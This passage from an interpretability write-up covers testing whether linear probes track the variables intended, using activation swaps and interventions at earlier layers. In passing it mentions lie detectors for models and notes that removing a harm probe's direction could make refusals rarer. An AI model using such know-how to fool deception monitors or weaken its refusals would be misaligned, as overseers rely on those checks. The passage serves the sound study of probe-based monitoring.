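These results are good evidence that variables the model uses can be more dependable than ones that merely correlate with success. But the tasks had known mechanisms, and the changes didn't alter the correct way to solve them. Nobody has an equally clear account of how a model lies, so the result may not carry over to lie detectors. Some early-layer activations also had a strong effect in the swap test but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not its final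 answer was right.

### When an intervention also tests the probe

Most of these experiments measure what the network uses, which may not settle what a probe tracks. Suppose a probe for harmful requests actually tracks their phrasing, and the model's refusals also depend on phrasing. Removing the probe's direction would then make refusals rarer. This would show that the model uses what the probe reads, but not that the probe tracks harm.

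Researchers learn little about which variable a linear probe tracks by changing an activation at the layer the probe reads. If they move the activation by a distance d along a direction v, the probe's score changes by d(w·v), where w is the probe's weight vector. They can calculate this change without running the network, and it shows only how much the probe's direction overlaps with v.

Intervening at an earlier layer is more informative, because the network then computes the activation the probe reads. To test a probe for a city's language, researchers could swap the country several layers earlier and record the probe's score. They would need a swap that changes the country in the model's answers but not the language. If the probe's score still changed, the probe would be responding at least partly to the country.
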